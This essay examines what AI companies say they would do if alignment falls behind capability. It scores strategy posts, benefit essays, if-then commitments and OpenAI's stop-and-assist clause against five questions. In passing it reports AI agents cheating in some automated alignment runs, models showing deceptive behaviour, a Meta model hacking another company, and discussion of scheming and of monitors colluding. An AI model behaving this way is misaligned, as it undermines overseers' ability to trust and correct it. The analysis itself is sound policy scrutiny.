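# What AI Companies Say They Would Do If Alignment Falls Behind Capability

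## What a plan for failed alignment would have to say

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system's capability is what it can do, such as write software, design a drug or find a weakness in a bank's network. Its alignment is how far it acts as its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. A system can be very capable and poorly aligned. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives examples of misalignment: an AI whose actions for its user have harmful side effects, and one that undermines human control.

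The leaders of these companies write benefit essays, which mainly describe the good that advanced AI could bring, such as cures for diseases, and strategy posts, which set out how a company will develop AI. A contingency plan states what a company will do if alignment does not keep up with capability. It may be one paragraph of a strategy post or part of a safety framework, the published policy in which a company links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require.

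In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three things that safe development needs: progress on safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold capability back when safety requires it. Contingency plans concern the third. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that when people grant that survival might depend on slowing down and still oppose it, their position for that case amounts to "our plan is to die".

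### Two assumptions on the way to abundance

Strategy posts usually assume that developers can get from today's systems to the promised benefits by releasing models step by step and correcting problems in time. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

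OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long stretches revealed unwanted behaviour that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. But these failures were visible, and the company could survive them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research in general lacks safe feedback loops of this kind. Nobody can put a very powerful system where it could do serious harm just to see whether it does.

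In a 2025 post, OpenAI says that the risks of a model may become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, and promises to "work hard to figure out how to mitigate those risks". The measures it mentions all restrict release: testing in secure settings, limiting access to trusted users, and releasing tools the AI has made instead of the AI itself. The post names no condition under which OpenAI would stop training a more capable successor, though it leaves "hard tradeoffs" to the company's safety framework. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post's burden of proof inclined the company towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

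Strategy posts also assume that AI will help solve alignment. The argument is partly about speed. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries that AI will accelerate capability work while safety work still depends on a few slow humans. OpenAI believes that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), but adds that "it's not yet proven".

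There is now some evidence in its favour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief). The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and kept improving their scores on public tests. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on every one. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' best result was selected from roughly 150 attempts. The experimenters also found cheating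 in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

The important word in the title is "well-characterized", which means that people already know how to measure these failures. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the rest, where human judgement is systematically unreliable. If automated research found no way to align the next model, everyone would know, and a contingency plan can deal with that. But the research might instead look convincing and be wrong. Suppose AI agents write ten papers, each giving some reason to think the next model is safe. If all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide little more evidence than one, and a company that treats them as independent will deploy the model with confidence.

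A plan that starts only when somebody finds evidence of danger would never start if the danger went undetected. Requiring the company to show that a system is safe, and to stop if it cannot, protects better, though a flawed demonstration could still pass. Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research describes a simpler way to fail, in which the AIs doing the research are good enough but the company gives them too little time or computing power. Carlsmith strongly advocates this approach, but he says he has no clever answer to the problem and falls back on holding capability back, so he too needs a plan for slowing down.

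### The gap in numbers

A company can work hard on safety and still fall behind. To use invented numbers, suppose capability and safeguards both start at 1, and safeguards are just good enough when the two are equal. If capability doubles every four months and safeguards double every six, then after a year capability is at 8 and safeguards are at 4. Although the safeguards have improved fourfold, they are now only half as good as they need to be.

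| Month | Capability | Safeguards | Capability ÷ safeguards | Pause needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 months |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 months |
| 15 | 13.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 7.5 months |

The last column assumes that capability stops growing while safeguards keep doubling every six months. At these rates, every two months of unchecked growth add one month to the pause needed.

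If the company notices three months late, it stops at month 15 instead of month 12, needs seven and a half months instead of six, and resumes at month 22.5 instead of month 18. It also spends three extra months running systems that it cannot make safe. If it began with a six-month lead over its nearest rival, stopping on time would use up the whole lead, while stopping late would leave it about six weeks behind. In this example, how soon the company notices is all that determines whether it does what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", which is slowing down within one's lead, or "dropping out of the race", which is slowing down so much that one falls behind.

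Real companies have no such units, and safeguards might not keep improving at the same rate during a pause. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says some safety methods work only on large models, so freezing capability could also slow safety work. Moving staff and computers to safety could speed that work up. Some capabilities might require advances in basic science that take an unpredictable amount of time, in which case nobody could fill in the last column.

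### What a company could do, and what it would cost

The most direct response is to pause some or all training or deployment for a time. A company that pauses loses sales of the delayed model and some or all of its lead. If its rivals carry on, they still pose the danger it paused to avoid, which is why companies often argue that one company cannot usefully pause alone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a 2025 paper, cites the researcher Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their own rules.

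Pacing is milder than a full pause. The company keeps training but slows capability growth so that safety work can keep up. In the invented example, if the company lengthened capability's doubling time from four months to twelve at the end of the first year, the gap would close a year later, with capability and safety both at 16. That is twice as long as a full pause would take, and the safeguards would be inadequate until then.

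A company could also share what it has found, or help others. Anthropic's 2023 post has an early plan of this sort. If safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, the company's role would be to gather evidence of that and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. In a slightly less hopeless case, the effort might go into safety research while AI progress is halted. Anthropic gave no test for telling which case it was in and did not say who would decide. A company that publishes a warning sacrifices less than one that stops, but it tells customers, investors and regulators that its own product may be dangerous. Helping a rival is a bigger sacrifice, since it can mean giving up the market.

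Handing the decision to governments is the only one of these responses that could also restrain competitors. The company gives up control over its timetable. It may also have to give up some of its secrets, because Carlsmith doubts that countries could jointly evaluate and approve AI systems without sharing algorithms and other sensitive information. He also worries that international restraint would concentrate power. And a government may decide badly or too late.

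### Five questions

The idea of writing such decisions down in advance is a few years old. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked developers to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It wanted developers to keep safeguards ahead of dangerous capabilities, and to pause if they could not. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gave the general form of such a commitment: if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay development or deployment if necessary. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and is married to Anthropic's president.

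His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A company with such a model could release it only in ways that reliably kept that advice from a determined user, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If it could do neither, it should not keep the model. It is harder to write this kind of commitment for alignment. A test can establish what a model can do when asked, but the trigger for an alignment plan also depends on what the model would do when nobody is checking.

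Five questions, close to METR's headings, bring out what a contingency plan contains. What triggers it? Who decides? What does the company do? What allows work to resume? What happens if the company does not comply? Take two invented examples. One is a single sentence: "We would consider slowing down if risks grew." The other is a full rule:

> If the outside testing body finds that our newest model evades its safeguards in more than 1 in 1,000 trials, or cannot finish testing within 30 days, the board's safety committee will stop all training of more capable models within 48 hours. Training will resume when the same body has twice found a rate below 1 in 10,000 in new trials. If we train regardless, the national regulator will fine us 5% of annual revenue and may shut down our data centres.

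| Question | The single sentence | The full rule |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | "Risks grew", with no measure | More than 1 evasion in 1,000 trials, or an unfinished test |
| Who decides? | Nobody named | The outside body reports; the board's committee must act |
| What does the company do? | It considers slowing down | It stops training more capable models within 48 hours |
| What allows work to resume? | No condition | Two new results below 1 in 10,000 |
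| What happens if it does not comply? | Nothing | A fine, and possibly closed data centres |

A company could keep the first promise by briefly considering a slowdown and deciding against it. If it broke the second promise, others could see that it had. The second promise also bars the company from continuing when testers cannot reach a result. But this rule is only as reliable as its tests, and it would let through a model that behaves well during them and badly elsewhere.

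The restart condition is easy to neglect, and it can be too strict or too loose. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, because during a delay people keep dying of things that safe AI might prevent, and other catastrophes remain possible. He roughly estimates that, in an idealised world that could stop and restart cleanly, further delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year.

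Naming the trigger in advance matters because people get used to warning signs. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a rule from 2020 that would halt AI development once a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since met that condition, and development continued. The post concludes that companies should pause now. A defender of the companies could reply that the rule would have stopped systems too weak to do much harm, and Karnofsky himself expects many early tests to look ill-conceived within a year or two. Companies therefore have a fair reason to revise their triggers. But a company close to its own limit has the same freedom to revise, which is why METR wanted changes to be neither rushed nor opaque.

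An escape clause, which lets a company set its commitment aside, can also undo an otherwise complete plan. Karnofsky suggested one for when a developer not bound by the commitments is close to building a more capable model. Under METR's version, a company that carried on because of its rivals would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

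AI companies now commonly state a plan, but this does not show how far the plan binds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes if-then commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). His sentence does not specify the action, and it makes the trigger what the company "felt". Written frameworks are more detailed, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies on whether they would put development on hold until they had sufficient controls, and none scored above 50%, with eight scoring 25% or less.

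## What the benefit essays say about alignment failing

Altman's 2024 and 2025 essays for the general public do not promise that OpenAI would act if capability outran alignment, though a reader might expect them to if OpenAI had "always said" so. Essays about the future from the same two years by the heads of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft's AI division do not make that promise either. The essays treat the possibility of failure differently, and some leave it out. Altman makes alignment a step on the way to abundance, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that other developers have the wrong idea of alignment, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has promised, in an interview, to stop.

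### Leaving failure out

The most detailed of these essays is *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of its arrival, which would end most cancer, cure most mental illness and perhaps extend the human lifespan to 150 years. He is less sure about poverty, where his "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in the developing world. He also sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself.

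Amodei says at the start that his essay describes the world "if everything goes right", and that only the risks stand in the way of it. He addresses alignment briefly, in a parenthesis. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get things done, and that if the AI is unaligned, "we're back to talking about risks".

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of some problems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He does not list the time people might need before they could trust the system, and that omission affects his forecast for biology. The forecast depends on an AI that designs experiments and runs them, either through laboratory robots or by telling humans what to do. If such a system existed but its makers needed two years to be confident that it was not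 misleading them, his five to ten years would become seven to twelve. He counts from the arrival of powerful AI, so only a pause after that date would change his forecast.

Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. He would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority and to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. The coalition could instead use the lead to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls burning the lead.

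According to MSPoweruser's *Sam Altman wants to make AI cheaper*, Altman wants in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) to lower the cost of computing so that AI is accessible to everyone, and the dangers he raises are inequality and disruption to jobs. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he expects the price of a given level of AI to fall about tenfold a year. He also grants that AGI safety will probably require some unpopular decisions and limits, but does not name any. In a LessWrong discussion, *Altman blog on post AGI world*, one participant looked for the most defensible version of Altman's plan and arrived at a single superintelligence that keeps everyone safe, though that superintelligence would still have to be aligned.

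Meta published Zuckerberg's first essay on the subject, *Personal Superintelligence*, in July 2025. In it he promises everyone a superintelligence that helps them reach their own goals. He also expects "novel safety concerns", and says that Meta will have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it open-sources (publishes for anyone to run). Care about open-sourcing would limit what outsiders could do with a model but would not address a model that misbehaved inside Meta, even though the essay opens by reporting that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves.

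### Alignment as the first step

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) went further than his earlier essays by proposing an order of events. Most of the essay is a forecast. AI agents do real cognitive work in 2025, systems that reach new insights probably follow in 2026, and robots that can act in the physical world may follow in 2027. In the 2030s, intelligence and energy become "wildly abundant". Altman also thinks existing tools are already speeding up AI research, which he calls a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors.

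Near the end of the essay, Altman suggests that the best path might be for developers to solve the alignment problem first, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He would consider alignment solved if developers could "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which exploits people's short-term preferences to keep them scrolling. He does not say what OpenAI would do if nobody solved alignment.

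Altman's list puts alignment before distribution but doesn't mention construction. The word "then", which introduces distribution, could generously be read as a rule against wide release without a guarantee of alignment. That rule would be stricter than anything in OpenAI's safety posts, but it would still let OpenAI train a superintelligence and use it internally to build the next one, as long as the company had not yet made it cheap and available. OpenAI was also already distributing AI without such a guarantee. Altman notes that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day and that a small misalignment, multiplied across them, could do a great deal of harm.

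He is also optimistic about mistakes in distribution, writing that society is resilient and that people will learn and adapt quickly when things go wrong. On his own account, developers would already have solved alignment by then. He offers no similar reassurance about alignment itself, where a mistake could be much harder to undo. He does not have a finished definition of success either, since he asks the world to start discussing what "collective alignment" means. He gives rough dates for nearly every benefit in the essay but none for alignment. Judged against the five questions, the guarantee looks like a condition for going ahead, but he doesn't say how it would be tested or who would apply the test.

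The following spring, Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026), which is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to make sure they have "sufficiently solved" serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further". This is the outline of a contingency plan, since it implies that OpenAI would hold back, involves people outside the company, and gives a condition for continuing. Altman does not say what would start such a period, or what OpenAI would do if the others declined to take part.

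The principle can also change. Altman promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI changes its principles, so the public would learn of a retreat but could not prevent one. He also says the worry that made OpenAI hesitate to publish GPT-2, an early language model, was misplaced, and the lesson he takes from it is the value of releasing systems step by step. Someone deciding whether to hold back a later model might draw the less careful lesson that fears about the last model came to nothing.

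By 30 November 2026, Altman was writing about limits on capability itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and co-founder Greg Brockman argue that keeping people in charge is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They present this as a starting point for safety standards that developers would share. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the effect of their proposal depends heavily on where the limit is set.

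### Safety through a balance of power

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026 with a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He promises every person an agent, a tutor and tools for starting a business, free or at a low price, and then discusses risk at length. He calls the usual view of alignment "fundamentally flawed" because people want incompatible things, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them. Meta would instead align each agent with the person who uses it, within legal and safety limits, and rely on many agents to check one another. He argues that the courts would become less fair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

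Altman puts alignment before distribution. Zuckerberg treats distribution as the evidence of alignment. He argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to an agent that works against them, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising their agents, developers must have solved the problem. Altman's example of a misaligned system, the social media feed, counts against this, because billions of people use such feeds, including Meta's. Zuckerberg could reply that people will demand more of an agent that manages their health and money than of a feed. Still, popularity reflects only what users notice, and researchers worry most about alignment failures that people are bad at noticing.

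A balance of power also requires the agents to fail independently. If Meta ran a billion agents on one model with a hidden flaw, they would all share the flaw, and none would be well placed to catch it in the others. Zuckerberg partly addresses this problem, because he wants several leading companies whose models have different values.

He thinks a company will fall behind if it doesn't devote a lot of computing power to recursive self-improvement, but that doing so may create the single dominant system he fears. He proposes that Meta and others build enough data centres to pursue self-improvement while still devoting most of their capacity to people's own goals. If a self-improving system gives "any indication of harmful behavior", he says companies should "coordinate and adjust appropriately".

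It is hard to know what the essay's contingency plan for misalignment would require. The trigger is very sensitive. The headline of *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) places the essay only days after a Meta model hacked another company. "Adjust" could mean anything from adding a filter to halting completely. Zuckerberg adds that an AI pursuing its own goals is not inherently harmful, even if many people do not share those goals, as long as the balance of power favours people. On that view, Meta could reasonably carry on after finding that a system was misaligned.

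Zuckerberg does say who decides on releases. Meta is giving its independent board the power to approve safety criteria and to review whether each model meets them. This adds a real check, but he acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company, so it is unclear how long directors could hold out against him. The board's power also does not cover training. Elsewhere in the essay, he says the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves. If the board blocked a release but let Meta keep using the model internally, it would create a version of that scenario.

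Zuckerberg allows for delay only if American companies are ahead by more than a few months, when he thinks taking longer might lead to safer solutions. Otherwise, he thinks a delay of even a month could give up the lead. His position resembles a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise that applies only if rivals are in a stated position, but he does not promise to use the extra time.

### A promise to stop

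Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, is more troubled by alignment than the others. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), he promised an AI companion for everyone who wants one, expert medical diagnosis available everywhere and, before 2040, cheap and abundant renewable energy. He also wrote that nobody he had met, in any company or research field, had a reassuring explanation of how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe, and that developers would have to contain and align a self-improving system constantly, for as long as it existed.

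Suleyman's response is to build something that needs less alignment. "Humanist" superintelligence would consist of systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with limits on how far they can act alone. This is better than giving no answer, because it might work even if alignment research fell behind. It is less clear that Microsoft's plans fit this approach. A diagnostic system has a narrow job, but a companion that helps people learn, get things done and bear the mental load of everyday life would need to be rather general. Suleyman also asks how sure developers are that they will not lose control, and "who makes that assessment?" This is almost word for word the second of the five questions, and he does not answer it.

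Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. In December, Suleyman went further and told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft "won't continue to develop" a system that has the potential to run away from people until it can prove that the system would remain safe. He thought this position was new in the industry and that everyone should agree to it.

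Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) summarised Microsoft's pledge as one to halt the work if it posed a threat to people. Suleyman's own wording is a stronger plan because it requires the company to demonstrate safety, rather than requiring somebody to discover a threat first. Later in the same interview, though, he agreed with a weaker formulation, that Microsoft would not release a superintelligence until the company was confident of controlling it.

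Microsoft's position therefore depends on which systems have the potential to run away. Suleyman named three capabilities that raise the risk: setting their own goals, improving their own code and acting autonomously. He saw no indication that systems were improving themselves or operating autonomously yet, and expected such capabilities within five or perhaps ten years. Yet Zuckerberg had called self-improvement at Meta slow but "undeniable" that July, and Altman had described a larval version of it in June. They may have meant different degrees of self-improvement, and a trigger has to specify which degree counts. Without a measure, Microsoft can decide for itself that none of its systems qualifies. Even when the capabilities do appear, Suleyman asks for caution, audits, more government involvement and public declarations of how close developers are, but he does not say that the work would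 stop.

### The texts against the five questions

In the table, an answer counts in full only if an outsider could tell whether the company had kept to it. Vaguer answers count as partial.

| Text | Does it mention alignment failing? | What response does it name? | Questions answered, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | In a parenthesis | None | 0 |
| Altman, *The Intelligence Age* (2024) | No; the risks are inequality and jobs | None | 0 |
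| Altman, *Three Observations* (2025) | Only by implication | Unnamed limits for safety | 0 |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | Small misalignments, but not failure to solve the problem | None | 0, with 1 partial (condition for going ahead) |
| Meta, *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) | Only as "novel safety concerns" | Care over open-sourcing | 0 |
| Suleyman, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) | Yes, at length | Narrower systems with less autonomy | 0 |
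| Suleyman's interview with Bloomberg (2025) | Yes | Stop developing the system | 1 (action), with 2 partial (trigger, restart) |
| Altman, *Our principles* (2026) | Yes, in one sentence | Solve the problems with others before proceeding | 0, with 3 partial (decider, action, restart) |
| Meta, *The Future is for Everyone* (2026) | Yes, at length | "Coordinate and adjust" | 1 (decider, for releases only), with 1 partial (trigger) |

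The later texts score better. The two full answers come from an interview and from a company that rejects the usual idea of alignment. None of the nine texts describes what would happen if the company did not comply.

### Whether the plan can be somewhere else

A defender of these essays would object that an essay about curing disease does not have to include a safety policy. Amodei gives a good version of this defence. He explains that he and Anthropic usually write about risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, and that he wants for once to describe what people are working towards. When he published the essay, Anthropic had a separate policy that promised a pause if safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in 2026, the same year Amodei wrote essays about slowing development.

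Altman's "always said" has some support in a 2023 strategy post, which LessWrong carried as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. In it, he expected that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without robust methods to align and control them, as Outlook Business reported in *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Microsoft and Meta have safety frameworks.

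The defence works only if the other document has what the essay lacks. In his 2023 sentence, Altman predicts what several companies will need to do together. OpenAI's 2025 sentence is about deployment, so it would allow training to continue. A reader who went from *The Gentle Singularity* to either one would still not learn what OpenAI would do if it could not align its next model. The defence also fits some essays better than others. Amodei declined to discuss risk and explained why, but Altman included alignment in his "best path forward" and Zuckerberg wrote a whole section about existential risk, so they cannot say that the subject belongs in another document.

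Critics of the essays also object that people read them as forecasts, and there is some evidence that they do. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* presented *The Gentle Singularity* as a set of bold predictions and described "a kind of inevitability" in it. A sympathetic newsletter, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, asked whether the timeline was too cheerful and too short. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) put the essay's readership at nearly 600,000 and took its central thesis to be that AI is "all upside". That is unfair to Altman, who mentions whole classes of jobs disappearing and the need to solve alignment, but it shows that those passages made little impression on at least one professional reader.

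Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (January 2025) said it increasingly felt as though people were living in Amodei's world. It treated the coalition of democracies in his essay as a plan for the country and called it "woefully under-specified". Its objections were about war, weapons and slow institutions. It did not discuss what would happen if the AI at the centre of the plan turned out to be unaligned, a possibility Amodei had set aside in a parenthesis.

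These few published reactions cannot show what most readers believed, but some readers did notice. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts, then accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* reported similar complaints that the 2026 essay used a lot of utopian language but gave few specifics.

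The defence therefore excuses the missing plan, at least in Amodei's case, but an author who gives dates should still tell readers what condition they depend on, which takes only a sentence or two. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, did this in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025). He stated his beliefs that AI can be a positive force and that developers can solve technical alignment, said he would not defend either claim there, and discussed what could go wrong even if both were true. Amodei's "if everything goes right" comes close to this. Altman could have written that his dates would slip if alignment took longer than expected.

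### A pessimistic essay from inside OpenAI

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Barak quotes Amodei's list of cures and allows that a golden age is quite possible, but then assumes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly. He works through catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a seizure of power by a few people and a global shift towards authoritarian states. He guesses that a disaster would be a "hot mess" in which several lesser failures combined. The essay gives his own views and does not commit OpenAI to anything.

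Barak makes an argument about alignment that the benefit essays lack. He thinks today's models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they misunderstand a task or cheat at it but do not pretend to do it while secretly pursuing another goal. If that is right, developers can use one model to monitor another, and adding monitors will catch more failures, which it would not do if they all colluded. Barak does not claim that this will last as models become more capable, and he admits that testing for scheming will get harder as models become more aware of their situation.

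Barak then considers what happens when AI systems build their successors. Each system's misalignment will depend on that of the one before, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed exactly level, so it will either grow or shrink, and the change will compound. To use invented numbers, if each generation is 10% less misaligned than the last, about 35% of the original misalignment remains after ten generations. If each is 10% more misaligned, the total after ten generations is 2.6 times the original. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink, and thinks this depends more on execution and investment than on new discoveries. If it grows instead, he writes, "we could end up in a bad place".

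A company could turn this into a trigger by measuring misalignment in each generation and no longer handing research to the models if it rises. Barak does not propose such a trigger, and the measurement would be least reliable when it matters most, which is when the models are hiding something. But he has at least identified a quantity that a company could track, as it rises or falls, to see whether its plan was working.

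He also asks whether developers could stop, and points out that "pausing AI" can mean very different things. A company might stop training larger models, stop improving the ones it has, stop all AI research or only capability research, stop expanding its services, or switch existing models off. Suleyman's promise not to "continue to develop" a dangerous system could cover several of these or just one. If companies froze new models but kept selling old ones, Barak expects that they might compete even harder to win customers before the freeze ended.

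He thinks the most compelling reason for a pause is that safety research could catch up. He doubts that governments would use the time well, because they have responded slowly to climate change, though they moved fast on COVID-19. Outsiders would also struggle to verify a pause, because alignment research can look like capability research and a company might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Very intrusive checks could concentrate power, and a pause could entrench whoever was ahead when it began. He still wants a verified pause to be a policy option.

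Barak would rather keep releasing models widely, with strong safeguards and monitoring, than reserve the most powerful systems for internal research and national security, as some people would. He considers those the riskiest uses of all, because failures there can go unseen. He also argues that if a model is reliable enough to train its own successor, its developer should be able to make it safe enough for the public. This argument also implies, though Barak does not say so, that a developer should not let a model build the next one if it is holding that model back because it cannot trust the model's behaviour, and not merely because customers might misuse it.

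## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival

In April 2018, six years before *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI first published a charter in which it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI left the specifics of this stop-and-assist clause to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

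OpenAI explained that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI, which means OpenAI could succeed by its own standard even if another developer built AGI first.

### How dropping out could help

Suppose a careful company leads OpenAI by two months and every other developer by eight, and needs six months to make its next model safe. While OpenAI competes, the leader can pause for only two months before OpenAI catches up. If OpenAI drops out, the leader can take all six months and still be two months ahead of everyone else. It might need less time if OpenAI also lent it researchers and computers for the safety work.

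The benefit depends on how far the third company is behind the leader. If it were three months behind instead of eight, OpenAI's stopping would give the leader one extra month. So the clause works best when there are only two serious competitors, or when several companies have made the same promise.

OpenAI wrote the clause to deal with a race, and it would help only indirectly if alignment failed. The clause would not apply if OpenAI were in the lead and could not align its next model, which is the case a contingency plan most needs to cover. It also would not apply if a reckless company were in the lead. "Value-aligned" most naturally describes the people running a project, so a rival could qualify without knowing how to align its own system. OpenAI would then be helping a company with the same unsolved problem, though both would have more time to work on it.

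### What the charter leaves open

The charter comes closer to answering the question about the trigger than any of the other four. It gives a probability and a period, which is more than any of the benefit essays offer. But OpenAI wrote only that the condition "might be" typical, and the phrase "before we do" is ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI gave itself a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gave a careful rival 55%. The rival would meet the suggested condition, but OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to stop because it was ahead. If the estimates were reversed, OpenAI would have to stop competing because of a five-point difference between two guesses.

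OpenAI would have to stop competing with its rival and start helping it, but it is unclear how far it would have to go. It might stop training new models but keep selling ChatGPT, or it might hand over its staff and data centres. "Assisting" could also mean helping the rival reach AGI sooner, which would reduce the extra time the clause is meant to create.

OpenAI gave no condition for starting to compete again. If the rival's project failed, or new managers abandoned its caution, OpenAI would have to rely on whatever the two companies had agreed. The charter also contains no penalty for ignoring the clause.

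The promise also doesn't name anyone to make the decision. Somebody at OpenAI would have to judge a competitor's values and its attention to safety, and OpenAI has no stated test for either. There is some evidence of a company's attention to safety, such as how much computing power it devotes to safety and whether it lets outsiders test its models. Values are harder to judge from outside, and the people judging them would have a strong reason to decide that the rival falls short.

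The nonprofit that controls OpenAI is the obvious candidate to decide, but it is poorly placed to be impartial. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's governance, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, values the nonprofit's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. If OpenAI stopped competing, the nonprofit could lose much of that money, including what it plans to spend on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. The directors could therefore oppose a halt for charitable reasons as well as selfish ones.

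An early dispute showed that outside investors could also affect the decision. According to a New Yorker investigation quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while the company was negotiating Microsoft's 2019 investment, with preserving the clause at the top. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him.

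This account comes largely from Amodei, who now runs a competitor. The published clause also does not mention merging, and a veto over mergers would not have stopped OpenAI from ending its own AGI work or lending researchers to someone else. But Tech Brew, summarising the same investigation, describes Amodei's version as "merge and assist", with OpenAI donating its resources to the rival. If the people who cared most about the promise understood it that way, then about a year after making it, OpenAI gave a commercial partner the power to stop it from being kept in full.

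### Whether any forecast meets the trigger

OpenAI's published AI timelines have become much shorter. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), the company judged its systems to be closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, working with its human researchers.

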